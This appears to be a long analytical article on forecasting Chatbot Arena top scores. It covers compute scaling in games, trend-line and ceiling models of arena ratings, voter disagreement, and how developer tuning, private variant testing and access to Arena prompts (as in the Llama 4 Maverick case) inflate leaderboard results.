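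Other games give straight lines with different slopes. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters, and found the same compute exponent, 0.55, for both. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) relates the ratings of historical chess and Go programs to the compute they used while playing, so the comparison with Hex is not exact.

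| Game | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent $\alpha$ | Expected win rate with twice the compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.3 | 71% | Jones |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | Neumann and Gros |
| Chess | 242 | 0.6 | 60% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Go | 246 | 0.6 | 60% | Thompson and colleagues |

The author calculated the win rates, the slope for Connect Four and Pentago, and the exponents for chess and Go. The slope for Hex is more than twice the others. Neumann and Gros say the reason is unclear but suggest it may be the type of game or the design of the networks. The curve has the same shape across games, but its slope can differ, so the slope for Hex can't be used to forecast votes between chatbots.

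Chess has the longest record. According to Thompson and colleagues, programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019, while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points (author's arithmetic). *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses another compilation, in which ratings rise from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011, and calls the slope "strikingly linear". That is also about 38 points a year (author's arithmetic), although the two histories probably share many programs.

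The ratings of the best chess programs kept rising at the same rate after programs overtook people. By 2021 the best program was rated 3547, 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. But the rules of chess determine the winner even when both players are far stronger than any human, while Arena relies on human voters to pick the better answer.

### From games to language models

A language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls with compute according to a power law. Predicting Arena votes from training loss takes further steps, and researchers have worked out only some of them.

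The step from loss to test scores is the clearest. In Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a question requires the model to get $T$ pieces of text right in a row, and the chance of getting each one right is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the part of the loss that better training can remove. Since $L = A\,C^{-k}$ for some constants $A$ and $k$, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-LT} = e^{-A\,T\,C^{-k}}$$

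Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. The error rate $\epsilon$ behaves differently. When it is small it is roughly $LT$, so

$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} \approx k\log C - \log(AT)$$

and the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$ keeps rising in a straight line after the test score has flattened. Progress on this scale is expensive: with the usual estimate of $k$, halving the errors takes roughly 90 times the training compute. The derivation treats the pieces of an answer as independent, which is an idealization.

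One reason to prefer ratings to test scores for long-range forecasts is that a fixed test runs out of questions that the best models get wrong, whereas the rating formula has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues therefore count game performance among the measures on which a lead in compute need not fade.

Measurements on real models also support this case. Owen (2024) fitted S-curves to the scores of many public models on two large collections of test questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU, as a function of training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, asked whether one underlying ability lies behind such scores. They collected benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then computed the first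 principal component, the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, and found that it explained nearly 80% of that variation. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that also puts many benchmarks on one scale.

Ruan and colleagues also fitted their method to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. In May 2024 they preregistered their formulas, which they later checked against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well, and much better than predictions from training compute alone. But the method predicts a model's scores on some tests from its scores on others, and it doesn't predict when a model of a given ability will appear. Each family is also a set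 of related models of different sizes, so a straight line within a family is no evidence about the jump between generations of a developer's models.

Nobody has derived the last step, from fewer errors to more votes. Even in games, Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on positions from a perfect solver poorly predicted how ratings grew with size. The case for steady gains in chat models therefore rests on fitting lines to the arena scores themselves.

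### A forecast that runs through the arena score

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn published a study that used the arena score as an intermediate step in forecasting how well the best AI agents would do on three benchmarks. Agents are models that use software tools over many steps. SWE-Bench Verified covers software repair, Cybench covers cybersecurity and RE-Bench covers machine-learning research.

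They compared six methods. Two go straight to the benchmark score from one input, either a model's release date or the logarithm of its pre-training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either the arena score or the principal component of Ruan and colleagues, and then convert it into a benchmark score. With release date $t$ and arena score $R$, the two-step method is

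$$R = a + b\,t \qquad\qquad \text{benchmark} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c + d R)}}$$

The first equation is the steady line. The second is an S-curve, since a benchmark score can't go below 0 or above 1.

Earlier work had mostly predicted the performance of the average model. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the frontier, the best performance available at each date, so they chose data points that trace it. Including the many small, cheap models that companies also release would have lowered the line. In these fits, the arena score rose linearly with both release date and log compute, with an R² above 0.91 for each.

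Such a high R² is weaker evidence of steady gains than it looks, because the record score can only rise, and almost any rising series fits a line well. Suppose the top score gains 100 points in one year and 50 in the next, and is recorded every six months. A straight line fitted to the five readings has an R² of 0.97, even though the rate of gain has halved. If the score keeps rising by 50 points a year, the line will be 35 points too high one year after the last reading (author's arithmetic).

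The slope also doesn't match the rise in top scores. *what is lmarena actually measuring*, a blog post that discusses the study, gives the formula as 159.42 times the year, minus 321,514.88. At 159 points a year, a new frontier model should win 71% of votes against one from a year earlier. On the March 2025 board, however, the top score had risen by only 117 points a year since May 2023. The line also runs well below the leaders of its own period. It gives 1024 for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, but GPT-4 had 1186 on the March 2025 board. It gives 1331 for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and had an actual score of 1404 (author's arithmetic). The post notes that the line ran low for models of mid-2025 too.

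The line fits Mixtral 8x7B much better. For Mixtral's release in December 2023 it gives 1143, which is 29 points above the actual score. This may be because the formula was fitted to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers more often publish training compute, which one of the two fits requires. Open models started far behind and then caught up, so their line would be steeper than that of the top score. If so, the top score rose by less than 159 points a year, and this line is the wrong one for projecting it.

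For the agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 agents with simple supporting software would solve 54% of SWE-Bench Verified, and agents that developers had heavily tuned would solve 87%. For Cybench, they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, they made a forecast only for the simple agents, predicting a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 matches a human expert.

### What the backtest measured

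To choose among the six methods, the team ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results for open models. In this expanding-window test, each method used only the earliest models to predict the next ones, then added those models to its data and predicted the ones after them. As in real forecasting, the predictions never used data from later models.

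Predicting benchmark scores from release date by way of the arena score gave an error of 0.095, on benchmarks that run from 0 to 1. Replacing release date with compute raised the error to 0.197. Keeping release date but using the principal component instead of the arena score gave a slightly lower error, 0.082. The team still chose the arena score for its main forecast, partly because Arena publishes scores for most leading models, while the principal component requires results on a whole set of benchmarks for every model.

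Ruan and colleagues mostly explain why the date predicts better than compute, even though compute is supposed to drive the gains. In their equations, each family has its own slope and starting level, so the same compute yields different amounts of ability depending on the recipe. A single line through all families treats those differences as noise. But recipes improve over time, so a later model is usually better than an earlier one with the same compute. The release date reflects that improvement, the growth in compute, and anything else that gets better each year. It is also exact, whereas the compute behind many leading models is an outsider's estimate. In addition, Pimpale and colleagues counted only pre-training compute, which leaves out the later stages of training.

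A forecast from the date assumes that every cause of past gains will continue at its past pace, so it can't account for one of them stopping. Compute-based forecasts can be used to estimate what would happen under different conditions, for example if spending stopped growing.

More importantly, the backtest measures errors on benchmarks and never compares a predicted arena score with the score a model later received. The arena score drops out of the calculation, because substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in the release date with slope $d \times b$. If Arena changed its method so that every gap between models halved, $b$ would halve, $d$ would double and the benchmark forecast would stay the same. A backtest error of 0.095 is therefore compatible with any yearly gain in arena points.

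The backtest could still show a bend in the arena line, but only if the benchmark scores bent with it. Even then, the S-curve makes some errors hard to see, because a 50-point mistake in the arena score changes the predicted benchmark score about five times as much when that prediction is near 50% as when it is near 95% (author's arithmetic). A direct test would fit the line to top arena scores up to some date and compare its predictions for later dates with the actual top scores.

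### The forecasters' own caveats

Pimpale and colleagues warn that an arena score is relative to the pool of models on the site, so it can change when the pool does. GPT-4-0125 gained 69 points in 2025 although the model itself did not change. That gain equals about five months of progress at 159 points a year (author's arithmetic), so a forecaster who fits the line to scores from one leaderboard and checks it against another can be wrong by that much even before any new model appears.

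They also stress how few data points they have, since only a handful of models are at the frontier at any time. Using two steps helps a little, because the line for the arena score can include models that nobody has run on the agent benchmarks, but the intervals remain wide. For tuned agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, the central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The intervals come from refitting the same curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data, so they reflect the scarcity of points but not the chance that the trend isn't a straight line.

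The last major caveat concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so use much more compute on each reply. The study included OpenAI's o1, the first well-known example, only as one data point among the tuned agents. Almost all the other models came from a period when gains came mainly from larger pre-training runs, so some of the team thought the forecasts were too low. Jones found that Hex players could trade training compute against compute during play, with each tenfold increase in the first replacing about a fifteenfold increase in the second. If chat models behave similarly, a trend line plotted against pre-training compute misses part of what raises the score, and one plotted against release date includes that part only once reasoning models enter the data.

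## The case that gains are shrinking towards a ceiling

A straight-line forecast assumes that next year's best model will beat this year's as often as this year's best beats last year's. People who expect a ceiling think voters will eventually stop noticing differences between the best models. Many everyday prompts ask for something like a polite email or a short summary, and good models already answer these well enough to satisfy most people. When a better model also gives a good answer, voters choose between the two more or less at random. These votes pull the two models' scores together, even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

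### The largest lead that voters can give

The argument leads to a formula. Suppose that a share $q$ of prompts can separate two models, and that every voter picks the better model on those prompts. On the remaining prompts each model wins half the votes. The better model then wins

$$P = q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

of all votes. Arena's rating formula turns this into a gap of

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

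points. If 30% of prompts can separate the models, the better one wins at most 65% of votes and leads by at most 108 points, even if its answers to those 30% are vastly better. The result is the same if undecided voters record a tie, which counts as half a win.

| Share of prompts that separate the models | Highest possible vote share | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35 points |
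| 20% | 60% | 70 points |
| 30% | 65% | 108 points |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 70% | 85% | 301 points |
| 90% | 95% | 512 points |

The formula can also be used in reverse. A 50-point lead means the higher-rated model gets 57% of the votes, so at least 14% of prompts must separate the two models (author's arithmetic).

The derivation assumes that voters always recognize the better answer. If they pick it only 80% of the time, a model that is better on 30% of prompts wins 59% of votes and leads by 63 points instead of 108. The derivation also assumes that votes split evenly when the answers are equally good. A model whose tone people like can win more than half of those votes, and its lead can then exceed the limit.

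The limit also depends on what undecided voters do. Arena discards skipped votes from its direct-chat battles, so those battles can show a wider lead. Suppose again that 30% of prompts separate two models, and that half of the undecided voters skip. The better model then wins 73% of the votes that count, and its largest possible lead rises to about 173 points (author's arithmetic). If every undecided voter skipped, there would be no limit. The scores of established leaders hardly changed when these battles began to count, so the effect has been small so far.

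### Why a chain of models can climb further

The limit applies only to two models that meet directly. If model A beats model B and B beats model C, each with 65% of the votes, but A and C never meet, the fit adds the two gaps and puts A 215 points above C.

In a direct match, the gap between A and C could be smaller or larger than those 215 points, depending on which prompts separate the models. If the same 30% of prompts separate all three, A would also win only 65% of its votes against C, a gap of 108 points. If Arena collected as many votes for that pair as for each of the other two, the fitted scores would put A about 145 points above C. But if A improves on B on different prompts from those on which B improved on C, then 60% of prompts separate A from C, and a direct match could show a gap of 241 points (author's arithmetic).

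Arena's scores rest on long chains of this sort, so the top score can pass any fixed limit as long as each new leader is visibly better than the last on some share of prompts. The top score has a ceiling only if that share shrinks from one leader to the next.

### A curve that levels off

The record since 2024 fits this pattern fairly well. On the present scale, the leader in March 2025 was about 127 points above the leader in March 2024, so at least 35% of prompts must have separated the two models. The leader in March 2026 was only about 62 points above the leader in March 2025, which requires at least 18%, about half the earlier share.

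If the yearly gain keeps halving, the top score follows

$$R(t) = 1566 - 125 \cdot 2^{-t}$$

where $t$ is the number of years since March 2025. The score then approaches 1566 and never reaches it. The author chose the three numbers in the formula (the ceiling, the distance to it and the halving time) to suit the record, and calculated the values below.

| Date | Curve | Top score on the present scale |
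|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1109 | 1276–1305 |
| March 2024 | 1316 | about 1314 |
| March 2025 | 1441 | 1441 |
| Mid-October 2025 | 1482 | 1451 |
| 18 November 2025 | 1487 | about 1486 |
| March 2026 | 1504 | about 1503 |
| Late September 2026 | 1523 | 1507 |
| 22 November 2026 | 1527 | 1527 |

The curve matches five of the eight values within two points, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can match a few readings of almost any slowing series. It is also too high just before long plateaus end, by 31 points in October 2025 and 16 points in September 2026. It does not fit 2023 either, because the top score rose slowly from GPT-4 to early 2024 and then sped up, whereas gains that shrink steadily towards a ceiling cannot speed up. Anyone using the curve therefore has to explain why it starts in 2024.

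The ceiling model predicts a top score of 1546 in November 2027, while a straight line at the average pace since March 2025, 51 points a year, gives 1578. The 32-point difference is larger than the usual margin of error on a leader's score, so people can check the prediction.

The 2026 plateau is not by itself evidence of a ceiling. The six Anthropic models in the top ten of Arena's November board scored within six points of each other, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored 20 points above the best of them. If there is a ceiling, Anthropic's models had not reached it.

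### The narrowing field

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field, is often cited in this debate for its figure on the gap between first and tenth place on Chatbot Arena. The gap was 11.9% in the previous year's edition and 5.4% by early 2025. The same calculation for 22 November 2026, when the leader scored 1527 and the tenth-place model 1501, gives 1.7% (author's arithmetic).

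These percentages mean little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1401 from every score, the leader would have 126 points and tenth place 100, and the gap would be 26% without any change in the votes. Even with a fixed zero point, the percentage for a constant gap falls as scores rise. A gap of 133 points is 11.9% when the leader has 1253 and 10.5% when the leader has 1404.

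Expected vote shares avoid both problems. The table uses assumed leader scores of 1253 in the first comparison and 1404 in the second, the leader's scores in March of each year. The ranges allow for dividing by either the first or the tenth score.

| Date | Gap in per cent | Gap in points | Leader's expected vote share against tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 11.9% | 133–149 | 68–70% |
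| Early 2025 | 5.4% | 72–76 | 60–61% |
| 22 November 2026 | 1.7% | 26 | 54% |

The narrowing also appears in these terms, but some of it comes from how Arena builds the board. The 2025 changes compressed the scale, so the 72 to 76 points of early 2025 correspond to roughly 60 on the present one, or 59% of the votes (author's arithmetic). The compression may have been stronger near the very top.

The board has also grown, from a little over 40 models in December 2023 to 427 now. Tenth place used to mark the top quarter and now marks the top 2%, so the gap between first and tenth would shrink even if scores were spread as widely as before. Developers also list several versions of a model, and six of the top ten places now belong to one company.

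A ceiling would narrow the gap between models, since the leaders would stall while others caught up. But the gap can also narrow because rivals learn to build equally good models, even while the best scores are still rising quickly. In the year to March 2025, the gap between first and tenth place roughly halved while the best scores rose at the fastest rate in the record.

### Hard and expert prompts

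If everyday prompts don't show the differences between good models, harder prompts should. Arena has two categories that could show this. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (May 2024) presented the older one, Hard Prompts, along with a script that thinned out often-repeated prompts. The script removed about 8.6% of the votes. If many of those repeats were trivial requests such as greetings, removing them made the remaining votes slightly better at separating models.

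Hard prompts have become much more common. Arena's Hard Prompts board had 4.46 million votes on 22 November 2026, or 48% of the total, up from about a third in LMArena's July 2025 data. The two figures may use different definitions or cover different periods, and direct-chat battles bring in more hard prompts. Still, when users ask harder questions as models improve, voters keep seeing new differences between models, which weakens the case for a fixed ceiling.

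The newer category, Expert, contains only the hardest prompts from expert users, about 5.5% of all prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared Expert scores with general scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 without its thinking mode and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. Claude would win about 65% of expert votes against Grok, so at least 29% of expert prompts must separate the two models (author's arithmetic).

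A lead like this barely shows on the main board. Winning 65% instead of 50% on 5.5% of prompts raises a model's overall share of the votes by 0.8 percentage points, or about 6 points of arena score (author's arithmetic). A developer could make its model far better for specialists and see no clear change in the top score.

Expert prompts also tend to widen the gap between older and newer models. LMArena calls the difference between a model's expert and general scores its "expert advantage". The median is +15 for reasoning models and −9 for the others. OpenAI's GPT-5 models score 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts than on the general board, while versions of GPT-4o score 29 to 39 points lower. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore at least 43 points larger on expert prompts. But xAI's Grok 4 has an expert advantage of +22 and its successor Grok 4.1 has −25, so the change in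 score from one to the other is 47 points less favorable on expert prompts than on the general board.

LMArena picked Claude and Grok to illustrate its point, so comparing them can't show how widely scores spread across the whole field. Expert scores also rest on only 5.5% of the votes, which makes a model's margin of error about four times as wide. That extra noise makes the scores look more spread out.

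The other categories give a more complete test because each ranks nearly all the models. The table compares Arena's main board with its software and IT category and its creative writing category, all as of 22 November 2026.

| Board | First place | Tenth place | Gap | Leader's expected vote share against tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1527 | 1501 | 26 | 54% |
| Software and IT | 1549 | 1531 | 18 | 53% |
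| Creative writing | 1525 | 1490 | 35 | 55% |

The leaders' scores are closer together on software prompts than on all prompts, and the same is true further down the board. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Granite 4.1 8B by 222 points on all prompts and by 197 on software prompts (author's arithmetic). Noise can't explain the narrower spread, because the software category has only a third of the votes, and the extra noise would widen the spread. The wider spread in creative writing, which has a sixth of the votes, could be partly noise.

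The results don't support the idea that harder prompts separate models better. This may be because programming tasks have correct answers, so once two models both write a working program, the voter has little left to compare, however hard the task was. Stories differ in style and imagination even when both are good. So the share of prompts that separate two models may depend less on difficulty than on how much the answers to a prompt can differ.

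The leader is only 2 points ahead of second place on hard prompts and 7 points ahead on the full board. Both leads are within the margin of error.

### Voters who disagree

Two scores can also be close because voters see clear differences between the models but disagree about which is better. For example, if one group gives model A 76% of its votes (a 200-point lead) and an equally large group gives model B 64% (a 100-point lead), A wins 56% of the combined vote, a lead of only 42 points (author's arithmetic). Every voter may have a firm opinion, but the pooled score looks much as it would if they had flipped coins.

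Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's votes are of this type. After opposite votes cancel, 28% of the decisive votes in their data remain. If all the cancelled votes were coin flips, 28% would be an estimate of $q$ for a typical pair, and the largest possible lead would be about 99 points. The true $q$ is probably lower, because with 52 models and about 67 decisive votes per pair, pure coin flips would leave about 10% uncancelled by chance (author's arithmetic).

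The paper favors another explanation, that groups of voters have consistent but conflicting tastes. A single ranking gives the actual winner a probability of 70% or more for only about one vote in ten, partly because Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength. Fitting a separate ranking for each language spreads the scores out much more and makes the predictions more confident. Five such rankings, chosen from 389, give the winner a high enough probability to "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking at the same threshold.

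The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because two meaningless rankings can cover all the votes. If a ranking has huge gaps between its models, either it or the same ranking upside down predicts the winner of any given vote with near certainty. Rankings fitted on few votes tend to have such gaps. In the votes on Italian creative writing, for example, the fit put four models in order even though they had been compared only within two separate pairs.

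Their comparison of tasks is more reliable because the groups are larger. Separate rankings fitted on prompts about mathematics, code or creative writing predicted votes hardly better than the single ranking did. If easy prompts were the main reason for the small gaps, the difficult tasks should have produced clearer winners. This result is consistent with the narrow spread on Arena's software board, and it suggests that disagreement between voters, or randomness in their votes, also compresses scores on difficult prompts.

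Disagreement among voters can explain a slowdown only if it grows, because constant disagreement would shrink every gap and every yearly gain in the same proportion. It might have grown, since early models made mistakes that nearly everyone disliked, and once those mistakes are rare, the remaining differences are more often a matter of taste. But Moondra and colleagues analysed votes from a single period. Testing whether disagreement has grown would require comparing votes from 2023 with votes from 2026, using pairs of models with the same time between their releases.

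## The case that top scores reflect tuning and selection

Developers can win more votes without making a model more capable. They can train it on the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors send, adapt its tone and formatting to those visitors' taste, and test many versions in private before listing one. Critics think the leading companies do all of this, and that a new record therefore partly measures how well a company prepared for the leaderboard. Their best example is a model that Meta launched in April 2025.

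### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick is a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta reported in its launch announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, that an "experimental chat version" of it scored 1417 on Arena. That score would have ranked second on the 17 April leaderboard, between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1439 and ChatGPT-4o at 1407.

Testers soon noticed that the model behaved differently outside Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the board. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some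 time. If this GPT-4o was the original from May 2024, which scored 1285 in March 2025, the released Maverick was more than 130 points behind the tested one. The tested version would then win at least 68% of votes against the released one. On the scale Arena used then, the top score had taken more than a year to rise 130 points (author's arithmetic).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top, and that the released version had not been tuned this way. The results support him, though he had a motive to play down a leaderboard on which the released model did badly.

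Style control would not have prevented this. The Decoder reported that the tested Maverick dropped only from second to fifth place with style control on, still far above the released version. Style control corrects for length and formatting, so Meta's tuning must have changed other things that voters liked. Some of those changes may have been real improvements for ordinary conversation, but the gap still shows how much a company can raise its score by tuning a model for the leaderboard.

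### Private tests

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed how much testing had preceded it. Its researchers came from Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and from several universities and institutes. They sampled battles from January to March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google. Including Arena's leaderboard for image questions, Meta's total was 43. These counts are approximate because models don't always identify themselves correctly. The sample also happened to cover the weeks before a large Meta launch.

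*The Leaderboard Illusion* also points to how quickly the lead changed in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November, a new version of ChatGPT-4o passed it on 20 November, and another Gemini model retook first place a day later. Developing a new model takes longer than a week, so the paper attributes the quick changes to companies testing several variants in parallel.

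Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, counting image models, and it said this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The 2024 policy, which LMSYS published, allowed anonymous tests, and a developer could withdraw a model during them. But Arena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed the option. The researchers found no private models from academic labs.

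Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't just report its highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this misses the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of variants, release the best one and keep the other scores private. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants the developer of a leading model had tested and how they had scored.

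### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants that are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of $s$ points. The best of them will on average score

$$c_N \cdot s$$

points too high, where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants $c_N$ is 1.54, so with a standard error of 5 points the published score is about 8 points too high. A standard error of 5 corresponds to roughly 4,000 votes.

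The excess shrinks as new votes arrive after release, because those votes did not affect the choice. If $m$ votes came from private testing and $n$ came later, about $m/(m+n)$ of the excess remains. The last column of the table assumes that three-quarters of the votes are new.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess at release | Average excess after new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
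| 5 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The author calculated all the values. Arena's own estimate was similar, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it falls to zero as new votes accumulate.

The top score rose by 41 points in the twelve months to November 2026, so the 8-point excess from picking the best of ten variants equals about a fifth of that gain. The excess affects the trend less, because the old leader may have had the same advantage. If both leaders were the best of ten variants, the two excesses cancel. Luck in selection can raise the yearly gain only while developers test more variants than before, and each extra variant adds less. Going from 1 variant to 10 adds 8 points, but going from 10 to 27 adds only about 2.

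Over a few weeks or months, however, luck can decide who holds the record. The top score gained 4 points from February to September 2026, less than the excess from testing five variants. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.1 each lost 8 points after their first scores, which is about what this calculation predicts, though two cases could also be ordinary noise. Such an effect doesn't require private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes how sorting any set of models by score favours those with lucky errors, even if each model was tested once on questions it had never seen.

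### When the variants differ

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation. Its summary box lists a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text lists about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, since more variants should bring a larger gain. These gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively (author's arithmetic), far more than the sampling error on a few thousand votes. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and that the simulation therefore had nothing to do with real scores on the site.

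The team also ran two experiments on the live site, using small models that can read images. In one, they submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model under two names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two scores. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. With margins of about ±21 on each score, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable (author's arithmetic). The experiment shows that scores based on few votes are noisy, which Arena does not dispute.

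The second experiment used two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that Cohere considered about equally good. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in voter preference. If the gap is typical, the scores of one model's variants have a standard deviation of about 30 points, close to the smaller of the two simulated spreads (author's arithmetic). But this is one pair of small models with wide margins of error, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the private variants of leading models differ.

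If the variants really differ, picking the top scorer captures a real advantage as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error is still 5. The top scorer will then be about 24 points above the average variant, with about 2 of those points due to luck and the other 22 due to a real advantage with voters that will last as new votes arrive (author's arithmetic). Arena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its critics reply that the winner is the variant that best suits Arena's visitors, which may not be the best one for other purposes.

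*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that testing 27 variants could raise a score by 56 points, or 32 with a better evaluation procedure. The estimate includes variation from the choice of judge and prompt design. Arena probably averages out much of this variation, because its thousands of voters write their own prompts.

Developers could also gain from which other models are on the board. Because each pair of models counts equally in the fit, ten near-copies of an opponent that a model beats unusually often would give those wins ten times the weight. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated this by adding ten copies of the opponent that suited each model best. Most models rose by one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to fourth. Including or leaving out a competitor's whole family of models moved others by up to four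 places. These effects would be larger in the crowded middle of the board than at first place, and the simulation is not evidence that any company has tried adding copies.

### Practising on Arena's prompts

A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt that Arena sends to it. Companies with more models in more battles therefore collect more examples of the prompts on which voters will later judge their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. Cohere raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants instead of one.

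Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, which publish more than their weights. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' own figure to 38.6% (author's arithmetic), close to Arena's. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but it gives the most data to the companies that already lead.

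Arena also retires models. The team found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The team also ran a small simulation with four models, in which the mix of two kinds of prompt changed over time. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. The team gave the models very different strengths on the two kinds of prompt, so the real effect is probably milder.

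Access to prompts is most useful if visitors keep asking the same things. Among 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena has thinned out very common prompts since July 2025, so memorized answers should now help less. The mix of prompts also changes. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% by the end of 2024, and companies with a steady supply of recent prompts can follow such changes more closely.

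The team tested the value of this data by training three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. The team then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using a version of GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
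|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70% improved the model's win rate by the equivalent of about 204 points on Arena's scale, with 154 of them gained by the time the share reached 30% (author's arithmetic). Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not improve, so the training taught the model to answer this kind of prompt in a way the judge preferred, and little else that MMLU could detect.

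Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes. The team had defended the result by noting that model rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6% with Arena's own. But that correlation was measured on models that had not been trained this way, and it may not hold for one trained on Arena data. The test also used a 7-billion-parameter model that began far behind its opponent. Leading companies already have vast numbers of conversations from their own products, so extra Arena data would probably help them much less. The experiment makes it likely that such data helps, but the 204-point gain can't be used to estimate the gain for models at the top of the leaderboard.

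### What Arena changed

In response, Arena updated its *Chatbot Arena Policy* with the promised sentence allowing all developers to test multiple variants. On 15 June 2025 it also began keeping a public list of retired models. Arena had first planned to mark a score as provisional only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The "preliminary" tag of September 2025 applies more broadly, to every model that appeared anonymously on the site before its release.

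Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also has a rule that would have caught the Maverick case. A developer that puts a model on the board before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must do so within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it has evaluated it again. Once testing of a public model has begun, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

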